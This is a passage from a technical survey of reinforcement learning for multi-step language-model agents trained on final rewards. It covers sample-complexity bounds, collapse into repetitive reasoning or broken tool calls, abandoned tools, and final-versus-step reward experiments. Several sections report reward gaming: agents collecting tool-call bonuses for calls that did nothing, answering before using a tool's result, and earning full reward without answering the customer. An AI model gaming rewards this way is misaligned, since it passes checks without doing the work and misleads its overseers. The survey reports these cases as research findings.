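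This argument works only if different runs pass through the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that when the situation is the entire text so far, the final situation contains the whole run, so covering single decisions becomes as hard as covering whole runs. The theorem still holds, but C may be exponentially large. Situations would recur more often with a shorter history, such as the two most recent observations and actions in Feng and colleagues' prompt, but that history might leave out facts that affect the result, which would violate another of the theorem's assumptions.

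### The price of a single number

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when only totals are observed. Their method also fits step rewards to totals, but it penalizes policies that the log covers poorly, so the log needs to cover only the best policy. The method needs about H⁴C/ε² runs, and they prove that no method can improve on the H⁴/ε² scaling in the worst case. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε².

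Learning from outcomes alone takes H times as many runs as learning from step rewards, or fifty times as many for a 50-step task, provided that some step-reward method reaches its lower bound. If a run can earn up to H in total and the learner may fall short by a tenth of that, ε is 0.1H, and the two formulas become 100H² for outcome rewards and 100H for step rewards. For 50 steps, that is 250,000 runs against 5,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of runs scales with H and aren't forecasts.

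In Ren and Xie's hard case, each step has one situation and two commands, transitions are deterministic, and coverage is good. Poor exploration therefore can't explain the extra factor, which comes from combining H rewards into one noisy number.

### When every step has to succeed

The result is very different if the outcome reward isn't the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which each step either passes or fails, and the run earns a reward of 1 only if every step passes. Learning from final outcomes can then take on the order of 2^H runs, even though C is at most 2.

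For example, suppose a lock with 20 on/off switches opens only if all 20 are in the right position, so all but one of about a million settings give the same result. A log of random attempts will probably contain only failures. If the lock instead showed whether each switch was right, a single attempt would reveal the combination.

One could turn the outcome back into a sum by recording in each situation whether anything has failed so far and giving the whole reward at the end. But random attempts would reach the end without a failure only once in 2^H runs, so C would become enormous and the difficulty would move from the reward to the coverage.

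Most agent tasks are probably less extreme. To put a clean cup in the cabinet, an agent must get several things right, but opening an empty drawer wastes only a step. The exponent should then depend more on the number of critical decisions than on the length of the run.

### When the agent gathers its own data

An agent in training usually generates its own runs, so it also has to discover which situations are worth visiting. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs about C·H³/ε² runs, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the reward and value models it considers. This is within about a factor of H of the number needed by a comparable method that uses step rewards.

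Here C stands for coverability, a property of the environment and the set of policies under consideration. It is the coverage of the best possible log, where a single mixture of situations and commands must cover every policy in the set. If only K pairs of situation and command can occur at each step, a log with equal shares of each pair has coverage of at most K, so C is at most K. K may be manageable in a small simulated house, but it soon becomes extremely large if every different history counts as a new situation.

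The algorithm looks for the most optimistic combination of step rewards and future values that fits the totals seen so far, then follows the policy this combination implies. The agent either does well or produces runs that count against the combination. The algorithm also makes runs that follow the new policy for only the first few steps and then switch to a fixed one, which helps separate the contributions of different steps.

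The learning algorithm has to fit the rewards and values at the same time. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the first step earns 0.20 whatever the agent does, and the second earns 0.20 for command A or 0.19 for command B. A mistaken reward model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B, so it correctly predicts a total of 0.39 for a run with B. An agent that first settles on this model and then plans with it keeps choosing B. It never tries A, which would expose the error by earning a total of 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38.

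The guarantee requires the candidate models to include the true rewards and values, and to be rich enough to represent the earlier values that the algorithm computes from later ones. Searching for the optimistic combination is computationally inefficient. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm for environments where a command always has the same effect.

### A hint that cancels out

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the final reward is disastrously worse. The agent first picks a direction from a long list of directions in a space with d dimensions. One of them is a secret target. The second command makes no difference, but both rewards depend on the direction chosen at the start:

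first reward = ⅓ (1 + m + b)

second reward = ⅓ (1 − m)

Here m measures how closely the chosen direction matches the target, and b is a small bonus for choosing exactly the right direction. With step rewards, the second reward indicates how close the chosen direction is to the target. The agent can combine this information from different directions to locate the target, and needs about d²/ε² runs.

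The rewards sum to ⅓(2 + b), so the hint cancels out. In one version of the construction, the average total reward is 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the target. The agent sees only a random 0 or 1 with that average, so even after finding the target, it would need several attempts to recognize it. The list can contain about 1.5^(d/2) directions, or 640 million when d is 100, and trying a wrong one doesn't indicate which to try next.

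This is consistent with their algorithm's guarantee, because each direction leads to a different second situation. Coverability therefore equals the length of the list, and C·H³/ε² is exponentially large too. Step rewards make the problem easy because the hint has a linear form, which lets the agent generalize from one direction to others.

The exact cancellation is contrived, but a success-or-failure reward can remove hints more simply, as when Feng and colleagues dropped WebShop's partial credit. The rewards with and without partial credit both arrive at the end of the run, so the amount of information in the final reward matters as well as its timing.

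### How far back can a final reward reach?

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular step was good or bad. Later steps blur the evidence, because a good start can go wrong and a bad one can recover. If at most a fraction η of the distinguishing information survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to judge step t is at least about

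1 / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

where Δ² measures how different the situations are immediately after a good and a bad version of the step. The number grows exponentially with the distance to the end.

For instance, suppose a run is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 2.6% chance of switching it to the other state. Then η is about 0.9 and, with Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to learn about steps up to about 110 steps before the end. If the chance of switching is 8%, η is about 0.7 and the limit drops to 32 steps. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon. Doubling the data extends it by only 6.6 steps in the first case and about two in the second.

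Learning takes less data with intermediate checks. Under what Emadi calls k-step partial supervision, the learner receives a correctness label every k steps, so evidence about a step passes through at most k steps before a check. For a 100-step run with η = 0.7, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ outcomes for the earliest steps with only a final check, about 12,500 with a check every 20 steps, and about 350 with one every 10 steps. Even spacing is best if all steps weaken the evidence equally. For the data requirement to stay polynomial in the run length H, the number of checks must grow as H/log H, which is almost in proportion to H.

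These bounds apply to a learner that judges a step from final outcomes alone, ignoring the situations in between. They are also a poor guide to how much it matters when the learner fails to judge the step. With a million outcomes and a success rate near one half, a step at the critical horizon changes the chance of success by about 0.05 percentage points. Such a step hardly matters under the current policy, though it could matter later. For example, a good plan at the start may have no visible effect while the agent keeps making mistakes in later steps, but a large effect once it stops making them.

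Emadi says these problems fall outside the setting of Jia and colleagues because coverage can become exponentially bad in long processes. But in the on-track/off-track example, a log could cover both conditions well and the results would still be compatible. This is because Jia and colleagues bound the total loss in performance, which can be small even if the learner misjudges steps that barely affect performance.

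### Which result applies?

| Source and setting | Final reward only | With step feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie: log with good coverage, rewards add up | about H⁴/ε² | at least H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie: log with good coverage, every step must pass | about 2^H | one run in the lock example |
| Chen and colleagues: agent explores, coverability C | about C·H³/ε² | up to about H times fewer |
| Chen and colleagues: agent explores, hint cancels | exponential in d | about d²/ε² |
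| Emadi: judge one step from outcomes | about (1/η)^(H−t) | about (1/η)^k with a check every k steps |

The favourable results most closely describe an agent that already succeeds in a fair share of its runs, on tasks where runs pass through many of the same situations. The final reward then contains enough information to learn from, though step feedback could still save a lot of data. An agent that almost never succeeds, on a task that gives no partial marks, is closer to the lock example. More data of the same kind would then help little, and the agent may need a better starting policy or some intermediate reward.

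### What ordinary training does instead

The favourable theorems don't guarantee that PPO and GRPO learn efficiently, because these two algorithms differ from the ones the theorems cover. PPO and GRPO don't search through possible reward models or deliberately visit unfamiliar situations. The lower bounds for learning from a log or by exploration still apply to them, as they do to any algorithm that faces the same problem with the same feedback.

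*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies policy-gradient training in a simplified language model in which only the final layer is trained and each prompt has one correct answer. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the model starts out guessing uniformly at random, α shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. For a ten-token answer with ten options per token, α is one in ten billion.

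A check after every token removes this barrier, because the learner can find the correct options one at a time. Ignoring other factors, the work required then grows with the length times the number of options at each position, which is 100 in this example. In the experiments, the success rate on prompts that the starting model had almost no chance of answering stayed at zero with final rewards but improved with token-level checks.

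Training can also make the best response harder to find, even from a good starting model. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response. Policy-gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many updates to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent it, but a penalty for drifting from a regularly updated copy of the model does.

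For a single task with a reward of 0 or 1, a rising average reward means a rising chance of success, so this failure can't occur. It requires partial rewards, which can help an agent get started but can also lead it away from full success, towards responses that are good but not the best. Both policy-gradient analyses treat a response as a single decision, with no input from an environment along the way.

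## Why does multi-turn behaviour sometimes collapse under a single final reward?

Agents trained on final rewards in real environments sometimes lose behaviour that the starting model already had. Papers use the word "collapse" for several different changes. An agent's reasoning may shrink to a few stock phrases, or its tool calls may become too malformed for the software to execute. (A tool is a program, such as a calculator or a flight-booking service, that the agent calls by writing a command in a fixed format.) An agent may also stop using its tools, or never start using them. Malformed calls can reduce success to zero, but an agent that stops using its tools may do just as well without them.

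### Repetitive reasoning

*RAGEN* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for multi-step agents, introduced the name "echo trap" for a collapse into repetitive reasoning.

Noisy credit could cause this narrowing even if no phrase is better than any other. In the earlier example with one decisive step in ten, the random pushes on the irrelevant choice at step 3 cancel only on average, so the probability p of the first command drifts from batch to batch. The average squared push from a run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Drift is therefore much slower near 99%, so a preference that gets there by chance will tend to stay there. The same should be true of a preference for a particular phrase.

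This loss of variety also slows learning, because near-identical runs tend to earn equal rewards, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. Noise can cause repetition through this drift, but it may not be the main cause in practice.

### Broken tool calls

Tool calls depend on control tokens, which mark where a call begins and ends and where the model's output for that step stops. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse involving these tokens in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to book a flight, fetch the invoice and then post about the trip. A run could last up to 30 steps and received a reward of 1 if both the agent's calls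 and the final state of the simulated services passed a comparison with a reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

At first, the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. As training went on, stray markers appeared in its replies. By the end, most of its output was a marker that opens a tool call followed directly by the marker that ends the step. Its average success rate on test tasks fell from 3.5% to zero, and the Qwen3 model's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

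The Qwen2.5 model could still use tools after training. Hao and colleagues also tested it on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, in two formats. In the format used in training, its score fell from 31.6 before training to zero afterwards. In ACEBench's own format, its score fell only from 26.0 to 24.75. This evidence covers only simple tasks, though. On ACEBench's multi-step tasks, the model scored zero in the benchmark's own format both before and after training.

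Hao and colleagues conclude that training over-amplified the control tokens. A plausible reason is that these tokens occur at nearly every step, so they receive many more updates than any particular tool name or argument. The final reward also doesn't show whether a run failed because of a misplaced marker or a bad decision. Their evidence is the spread of malformed outputs as performance fell and the test in a second format. Excluding the control tokens from updates would test their conclusion more directly.

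They then tried several ways of adding correct examples. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions, either before reinforcement learning or in alternation with it. Two other methods changed GRPO's groups of eight runs. One replaced a run with a correct solution. The other gave the model a hint in two of the runs, then removed the hint before computing the update. The last method added a larger model's written critiques of the agent's runs to the imitation data.

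| Training method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation alone | 16.75% | 20% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO with a correct solution in each group | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO with hints | 0% | 0.75% |
| GRPO alternating with imitation on failed tasks | 20% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus written critiques | 25.75% | 19.5% |

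Alternation worked for both models, while mixing help into the GRPO groups worked for neither. Hao and colleagues suspect that the mixed groups failed because the model would not have produced the helped runs by itself. The hints also mean that the model writes a run with one context and the trainer evaluates it with another, a problem Li, Cao and colleagues described for shortened histories.

The score of zero for imitation followed by GRPO on Qwen3 probably has a separate cause. That model did well for a while before it collapsed. Hao and colleagues blame an empty placeholder for reasoning that was in the prompt during reinforcement learning but missing from the imitation data.

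Imitation in the two alternating methods protected the training format but made the model worse at another one. With the Qwen2.5 model, these methods scored only 8.75 and 12.0 in ACEBench's own format, less than half the untrained model's 26.0. None of the remedies scored individual steps, so the experiments don't show whether step rewards would have prevented the collapse.

### Abandoned tools

In other experiments, the agent makes valid tool calls but then stops making them. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The model had two tools, Zoom to enlarge part of an image and Code to run a calculation.

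Three starting models each learned by imitation from 2,000 demonstrations. A quarter of the demonstrations used no tools. The rest contained one tool call each for the first model, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three models then received the same GRPO training for 32 updates, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Accuracy, before and after GRPO | Runs using tools, before and after GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO with tools disabled |
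|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4% → 67.7% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% → 66.2% | 50.6% → 5.4% | 68.9% |

The three models ended with nearly the same accuracy, but one used tools in three quarters of its runs and another had almost stopped.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with an idealized model of outcome-only training on a single question. Let p(τ) be the probability of a complete run τ, R(τ) its reward of 0 or 1, and A the average reward. The model assumes that

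dp(τ)/dt = (R(τ) − A) · p(τ)

so successful runs become more likely and failed runs less likely. Let I be the share of runs that use tools, C the accuracy of those runs, and D the accuracy of the runs without tools. The successful tool-using runs have a total probability of IC. Adding up the equation over all tool-using runs therefore gives

dI/dt = IC − IA = I(C − A)

The overall accuracy is A = IC + (1 − I)D, which means that C − A = (1 − I)(C − D). Substituting this gives

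dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows only while runs with tools succeed more often than runs without them, no matter how useful the tools would be to an agent that used them better.

The first equation also determines where tool use ends up. After time t, each successful run has e^t times its original weight and each failed run has its original weight, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Eventually almost all the probability belongs to successful runs, in their original proportions. If I₀, C₀ and D₀ are the starting values, tool use tends to

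I₀C₀ / (I₀C₀ + (1 − I₀)D₀)

This limit is the share of the initially successful runs that used tools. Suppose half of the runs use tools at the start, and runs with tools succeed 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. The limit is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. Tool use falls only from 50% to 40% because the gap between C and D closes as both approach 1.

### Can this model explain a fall to 5%?

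The idealized model correctly predicts that tool use falls, but it can't produce a fall that large. In the idealized model, successful runs never lose probability, so any probability that tool-using runs lose must come from failed runs. Tool use therefore can't fall by more percentage points than accuracy rises. This limit holds for each question, so it also holds for the average. But in the language model trained on four or more calls, accuracy rose by 23 points while tool use fell by 45, and in the one trained on two or three calls, accuracy rose by 20 points while tool use fell by 38. These measurements come from new questions, to which the equation doesn't strictly apply, but tool use also fell below 10% on the training questions for the language model with the longest demonstrations.

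The equation leaves out the fact that a real model can't adjust each run separately, because the same parameters influence its decisions on every question. A failed tool call on one chart can therefore discourage tool calls on other charts, including some where they would have helped. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their equation doesn't exactly describe GRPO.

Another difference is that accuracy stalled at about 66%, so the gap between C and D may not have closed. If C stays below D by a fixed amount, tool use falls to zero under the equation for dI/dt. This is consistent with a longer run, in which the model trained on four or more calls used tools on only 0.12% of questions after 64 updates, with accuracy still at 66%.

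### Is dropping an unhelpful tool a failure?

Under the final reward, it made sense for this agent to give up its tools, because disabling them before reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 43.5% to 63.5%. Frequent tool use also doesn't prove that the tools help. One agent used tools in 75% of its runs but was equally accurate without them.

Still, the agent stopped using tools that it could have learned to use better. Demonstrations with four or more calls averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in those with one call. In one chart question, a model trained on the demonstrations with more calls mistook 4G revenue (540) for total revenue (815), so the calculation it gave the Code tool ran but divided by the wrong number.

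Hu and colleagues therefore kept only 320 of those 2,000 demonstrations, the tool-using ones with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training text about the same. After GRPO, access to tools raised the new model's accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 2.7. The new model's overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 66.2% for the original. Its lead averaged 2.1 points over three training runs.

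Reasoning length doesn't account for all of this. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and run lengths reached 68.4%. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took a larger selection of 720 demonstrations and removed about half of the reasoning before each call, leaving the calls unchanged. Accuracy after GRPO fell from 67.9% to 65.9%.

The rate of tool use also dropped in the model trained on 320 demonstrations, from 58% to 3% after 16 updates, but it recovered to 19% after 64. Low tool use is not always permanent. But at a rate of 0.12%, with five runs per question, only about 0.6% of groups would contain a run with a tool call, so the agent would have little chance to discover that a tool had become useful.

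### Tools the agent never tries

If I = 0, the equation gives dI/dt = 0, however useful the tool might be. If an agent never calls a tool, GRPO has no tool-using run to compare with the others.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that operate a desktop computer. The agents could click and type from screenshots, or call text tools, such as one that directly sets the value of a spreadsheet cell. Suitable tools existed for 230 of the 309 test tasks, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking called a tool on only 55 tasks. It never called one for the video player VLC, although 16 of the 17 VLC tasks had suitable tools.

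Making tools available raised this model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the rate of a related model without explicit reasoning from 25.4% to 19.5%. Part of the improvement can't have come from using tools, because success on the VLC tasks rose from 24.7% to 40.0% without a single tool call. Fan and colleagues attribute that rise to the changed prompt and variation between runs.

Fan and colleagues next trained the reasoning model with GRPO on 74 tasks that it sometimes solved. The reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure, with small penalties for long runs. One training run, which also cut back the screenshot history, reached 72.9% on these tasks, compared with 55.8% for the starting model. On the other 235 tasks, the change was within noise. Changing the learning rate, the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the way rewards were normalized didn't improve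 success on new tasks either. The researchers attribute this to the sparse reward and to the lack of any successful calls to the harder tools for training to reinforce.

Adding a bonus for tool calls to the run's total reward had no effect on how often the agent made them, because normalization and averaging over the run's steps shrank the bonus to about 0.0001. Fan and colleagues instead added 0.1 directly to the advantage of any step with a new tool call that ran without an error. This was more than the final reward typically contributed to a step, which was about 0.07. Within 23 updates, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%.

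Success on new tasks still didn't improve. Almost all the calls ran without an error, but many did nothing useful. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The software reported success even when a search pattern had matched nothing, so the agent could earn the bonus for a useless call.

Fan and colleagues compared runs on the same task and found no significant difference in success with and without tools. When C and D are about equal, the equation from *PRIOR* implies that the final reward does not favour more tool use, so unused tools are not a sign that training assigned credit wrongly. The agent first needs to learn how to make tool calls that work.

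Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach that ability directly in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ToolsRL, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to zoom into, rotate, flip and draw on images. The first 200 updates reward the quality of the tool calls, not the answer to the original question. For example, a zoom earns more reward the better it covers the region known to contain the relevant object. The next 200 updates reward correct answers and give no reward for using tools. In this second stage, the agent made three to five tool calls per question, while an agent trained only with the answer reward made about one.

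The benefit of ToolsRL over accuracy-only training depended on the task. On documents that were often rotated or flipped, accuracy-only training raised the score from 50.2 to 62.6, but ToolsRL reached 77.3. On questions about tables, the score was 66.2 before training, 70.6 with accuracy-only training and 70.2 with ToolsRL. The agent trained only on answers therefore learned a good deal without using many tools, but it did much worse than ToolsRL when it needed to turn an image the right way up. ToolsRL also had the advantage of an extra training stage.

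Rewarding calls and answers at the same time worked less well, scoring 58.1 on the rotated documents, below training on answers alone. Dong and colleagues also tried a bonus for runs that used any tool and ended in a correct answer. That scored 71.1, but the agent often wrote its answer before calling the tool, so it collected the bonus without using the tool's result.

### Too many calls or too few

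A final reward can also destabilize training through what it measures. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained tool-using agents on tasks made up of several sub-tasks with known answers. The reward came once, at the end of the run, but it allowed partial credit. Suppose a task has n sub-tasks, and the agent solves m of them with c tool calls. Tian and colleagues compared three rewards:

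recall = m/n

precision = m/c

combined = 2m/(n + c)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

When the reward was recall alone, the number of steps per run grew rapidly until training collapsed. When it was precision alone, the number of steps dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. Training with the combined score stayed stable.

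The formulas explain why. Suppose the agent has already made at least one call, and one more call would solve another sub-task with probability q. The expected reward rises under these conditions:

| Reward | When another call raises the expected reward | After one sub-task of four, solved with one call |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | q > 0 | any chance of success |
| Precision | q > m/c | never, since the score is already 1 |
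| Combined | q > m/(n + c) | a chance above 20% |

A recall reward does not penalize useless calls, so the agent has no reason to limit them. Under a precision reward, an agent that has solved one easy sub-task in a single call does best to stop there. The combined score favours continuing as long as the next call has a reasonable chance of success, and stopping once all the sub-tasks are done.

With the combined reward, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 44.5% to 58.1% on the multi-step tasks in BFCL-V3, the benchmark on which Hao and colleagues' small models collapsed. Imitation learning produced the first 4 points of the gain and reinforcement learning produced the rest. The model's stability may not be due to the reward alone, because it was about ten times larger than Hao and colleagues' models and *ASTRA* filled its training batches only with groups whose rewards differed. But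 *ASTRA* gave all three of the rewards it compared only at the end of the run, so delay alone can't explain why two of them led to collapse.

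## When does a single final reward work well?

Agents can sometimes learn even when the reward is delayed. Several have improved a great deal on tasks of twenty to fifty steps with no reward until the end.

An early example is LOOP, the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). It trained an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing Python code. At the end of each run, the agent's reward was the share of the task's automated tests it had passed.

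Three papers gave agents a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on working copies of websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained customer-service agents, with GPT-4o playing the customer. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to AppWorld with a smaller, newer model and a method called CANOPY.

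| Method | Steps per run | Starting model | Success before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | up to 40 | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.2% → 71.3% |
| WebAgent-R1 | about 17 for the untrained model | Qwen2.5-3B, after imitation | 20.0% → 33.9% |
| MUA-RL, airline tasks | 21 to 23 on average | Qwen3-32B, after imitation | 31.1% → 45.4% |
| CANOPY | up to 50 | Qwen3-14B | 22.8% → 79.5% |

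With a limit of 100 steps at test time, CANOPY's agent reached 86.9%, the top score on AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success at fixing real software bugs from 31.3% to 47.9%, in runs of up to 80 steps. (In that experiment, the agent also lost 0.2 if it produced no patch to test.)

The final reward accounts for less of some headline gains than it appears to. WebAgent-R1's best result is 44.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 8.5% untrained, but its training started from a version that an earlier method, WebRL, had already brought to 42.4%. WebAgent-R1's own training enabled the model to solve about four more of the 165 test tasks. MUA-RL's gains were smaller on telecom support, which was not part of its reinforcement learning. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.8% on telecom untrained, 19.3% after imitation learning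 and 28.3% after reinforcement learning.

### Why reward only the outcome?

Training for tool use often adds rewards for formatting output correctly, choosing the expected tool, or making calls that run without an error. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for leaving these rewards out.

A single final reward works well when many routes can lead to the same result. One agent might look up a booking before asking the customer for a date, and another might ask first. If the database ends up correct, both earn the full reward. A reward for following a reference sequence could penalize one of them.

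The other reason is that the agent has fewer ways to game the reward, because it can't earn anything from well-formed calls that achieve nothing. Zhao and colleagues didn't test their reward against a denser one, but the experiments on unused tools support this. In Fan and colleagues' study, for example, the agent collected a bonus for search-and-replace calls that changed nothing.

An agent can still game a final reward if the final check is weak. The benchmark that MUA-RL trains on originally required the agent to tell the customer certain facts as well as make the right changes. Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could then earn the full reward without answering the customer's question. When the correct response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing may also leave the database in the right state.

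### A comparison with step rewards

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) compared a single final reward with step rewards on airline customer service tasks. The final reward appears clearly better, with 68% success compared with 54% for step rewards. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had already learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning. During training, it attempted each task four times, with up to 40 steps per attempt. It was tested on 50 other tasks, with four attempts at each.

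The step reward for a tool call was 1 if the call exactly matched one in the reference solution, and between 0.5 and 0.99 if it used the right tool with partly correct arguments. Looking something up earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. The penalty was 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

Modecrua and colleagues turned these into advantages with MT-GRPO, a variant of GRPO:

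Aₖ = Σₗ₌ₖ N(rₗ) + N(R)

Here rₗ is the reward for step l, R is the final reward, and N compares a reward with those of the other runs in the group, as GRPO does. The sum runs from step k to the last step.

This formula can produce "advantage misalignment", in which a step has a positive reward but training makes it less likely. Looking up a reservation earned 0.3, but most runs contained similar lookups, so after normalization its own advantage was only about +0.05. In a failed run, the final reward contributed about −0.87, so training discouraged a lookup that the agent needed to make. A purely final reward would penalize that lookup too, just as GRPO penalized picking up the cup in the failed household run, but here the designer had meant to encourage the step.

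Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the 14-point gap to misalignment. They attribute 70% to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the run with the final reward, and 25% to where the update was concentrated. By these estimates, the step rewards themselves account for about 4 points of the gap. No run combined the original step rewards with the higher learning rate, so the percentages are rough.

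The explanation for the 25% is also hard to reconcile with the method. Modecrua and colleagues report that, under the final reward, 27.5% of steps received no update, mostly routine ones such as lookups, and that 86% of the remaining update went to steps where some runs made a correct call and others didn't. But without step rewards, the formula above gives every step in a run the same advantage, so routine steps would receive no update only if every run in the group had the same outcome.

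Their other results make the gap harder still to attribute to sparsity:

| Training | Updates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, final reward | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, final reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, original step rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Changed advantage formula, original step rewards | 251 | 56.5% |
| Recalibrated step rewards | not given | 69.5% |

Without step rewards, MT-GRPO reduces to GRPO, yet the two runs with a final reward differ by 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the better of these runs and the run with step rewards. Training length may explain the difference between the two runs. When Modecrua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the final reward, its performance also fell significantly after about 70 updates.

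### Recalibrating the step rewards

The last row of the table comes from a procedure for correcting the step rewards. Modecrua and colleagues collected 5,952 runs, sorted the steps into types and measured how strongly the presence of each type correlated with success. They rewarded strongly correlated types in proportion to the correlation and gave weakly correlated types zero. They then computed the advantages and checked whether they pointed in the intended direction, repeating the procedure until they did, which took two or three rounds.

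Exact matches with the reference solution were much more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so they kept their reward of 1. Lookups were almost equally common in both (50.1% and 50.0%), so their reward went from 0.3 to 0. Lookups are necessary, but rewarding them doesn't help the agent tell a good run from a bad one. Database changes that weren't in the reference solution were more common in failed runs, so their reward went from +0.1 to −0.1.

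They also changed the advantage formula to

Aₖ = N( Σₗ₌ₖ γ^(l−k) rₗ + γ^(K−k) R ) + 0.3 · N(R)

where K is the number of steps and γ is 0.9. In the first term, the final reward counts for only about 12% of its full value at a step 20 steps before the end. This stops one bad outcome from swamping the rewards for early steps. On its own, the new formula recovered only 2.5 of the 14 lost points.

The recalibrated rewards beat the best run with a final reward by 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose more, from 44% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 63.8% of the time before training, 64.6% with the final reward, 57.3% with the original step rewards and at best 68.0% with recalibrated ones. That best version also used a different prompt and matched calls to the reference solution more accurately.

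Poorly chosen step rewards can therefore leave an agent worse than it was before training. Well-chosen ones did at least as well as a final reward in this study, so it doesn't show that less feedback is better. Modecrua and colleagues cite *WebAgent-R1* as finding that final rewards beat denser ones on web tasks, but that paper didn't test a denser reward.

### A model that already succeeds sometimes

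A final reward can't teach an agent much until some of its runs succeed. When Wei and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, their 3-billion-parameter model started at 6.1% and became slightly worse. It often produced incomplete or malformed commands and rarely earned a reward.

There is no universal threshold, though. Feng and colleagues' small ALFWorld model started even lower, at 4.1%, and reached 72.8% with GRPO. One possible reason is their penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, which gave the model a learning signal even when every run in a group failed. An average success rate can also hide differences between kinds of task. The web agent's 6.1% included 13.3% on the software-development site GitLab and zero on maps, where it had no successes to learn from.

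Imitation before reinforcement learning is not always necessary. CANOPY skipped it and started from a model that already solved more than a fifth of the tasks. In MUA-RL, reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on airline tasks from 23.5% to 41.0%, compared with 45.4% when imitation came first. On BFCL-V3, where the tools were unfamiliar, reinforcement learning alone did not help (19.6% before and 19.3% after), but the two stages together reached 28.4%.

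A higher success rate before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a higher one afterward. Wei and colleagues also trained a model to imitate much longer reasoning. It started reinforcement learning at 24.5%, compared with 20.0% without the longer reasoning, but finished at 30.3%, compared with 33.9%. They suspect it explored less because it had learned overly fixed patterns of reasoning.

### How many runs per task?

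Pu and colleagues argue that many apparent limits of final rewards come from making too few attempts at each task. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight runs has a 34% chance of containing the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. They turn this calculation into a rule for choosing the group size, n. If the success rate p is small and the trainer wants a fraction τ of groups to contain a success, then n should be at least about

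ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 5% and τ = 80%, this gives 32 runs, the number CANOPY used. With p = 1%, it gives 160. The rule assumes that runs are independent and that a small trial estimates p reliably, so Pu and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide.

They then retrained the AppWorld agent several times, changing one part of the method each time:

| Change to CANOPY | Effect on success, in percentage points |
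|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of runs instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 runs per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
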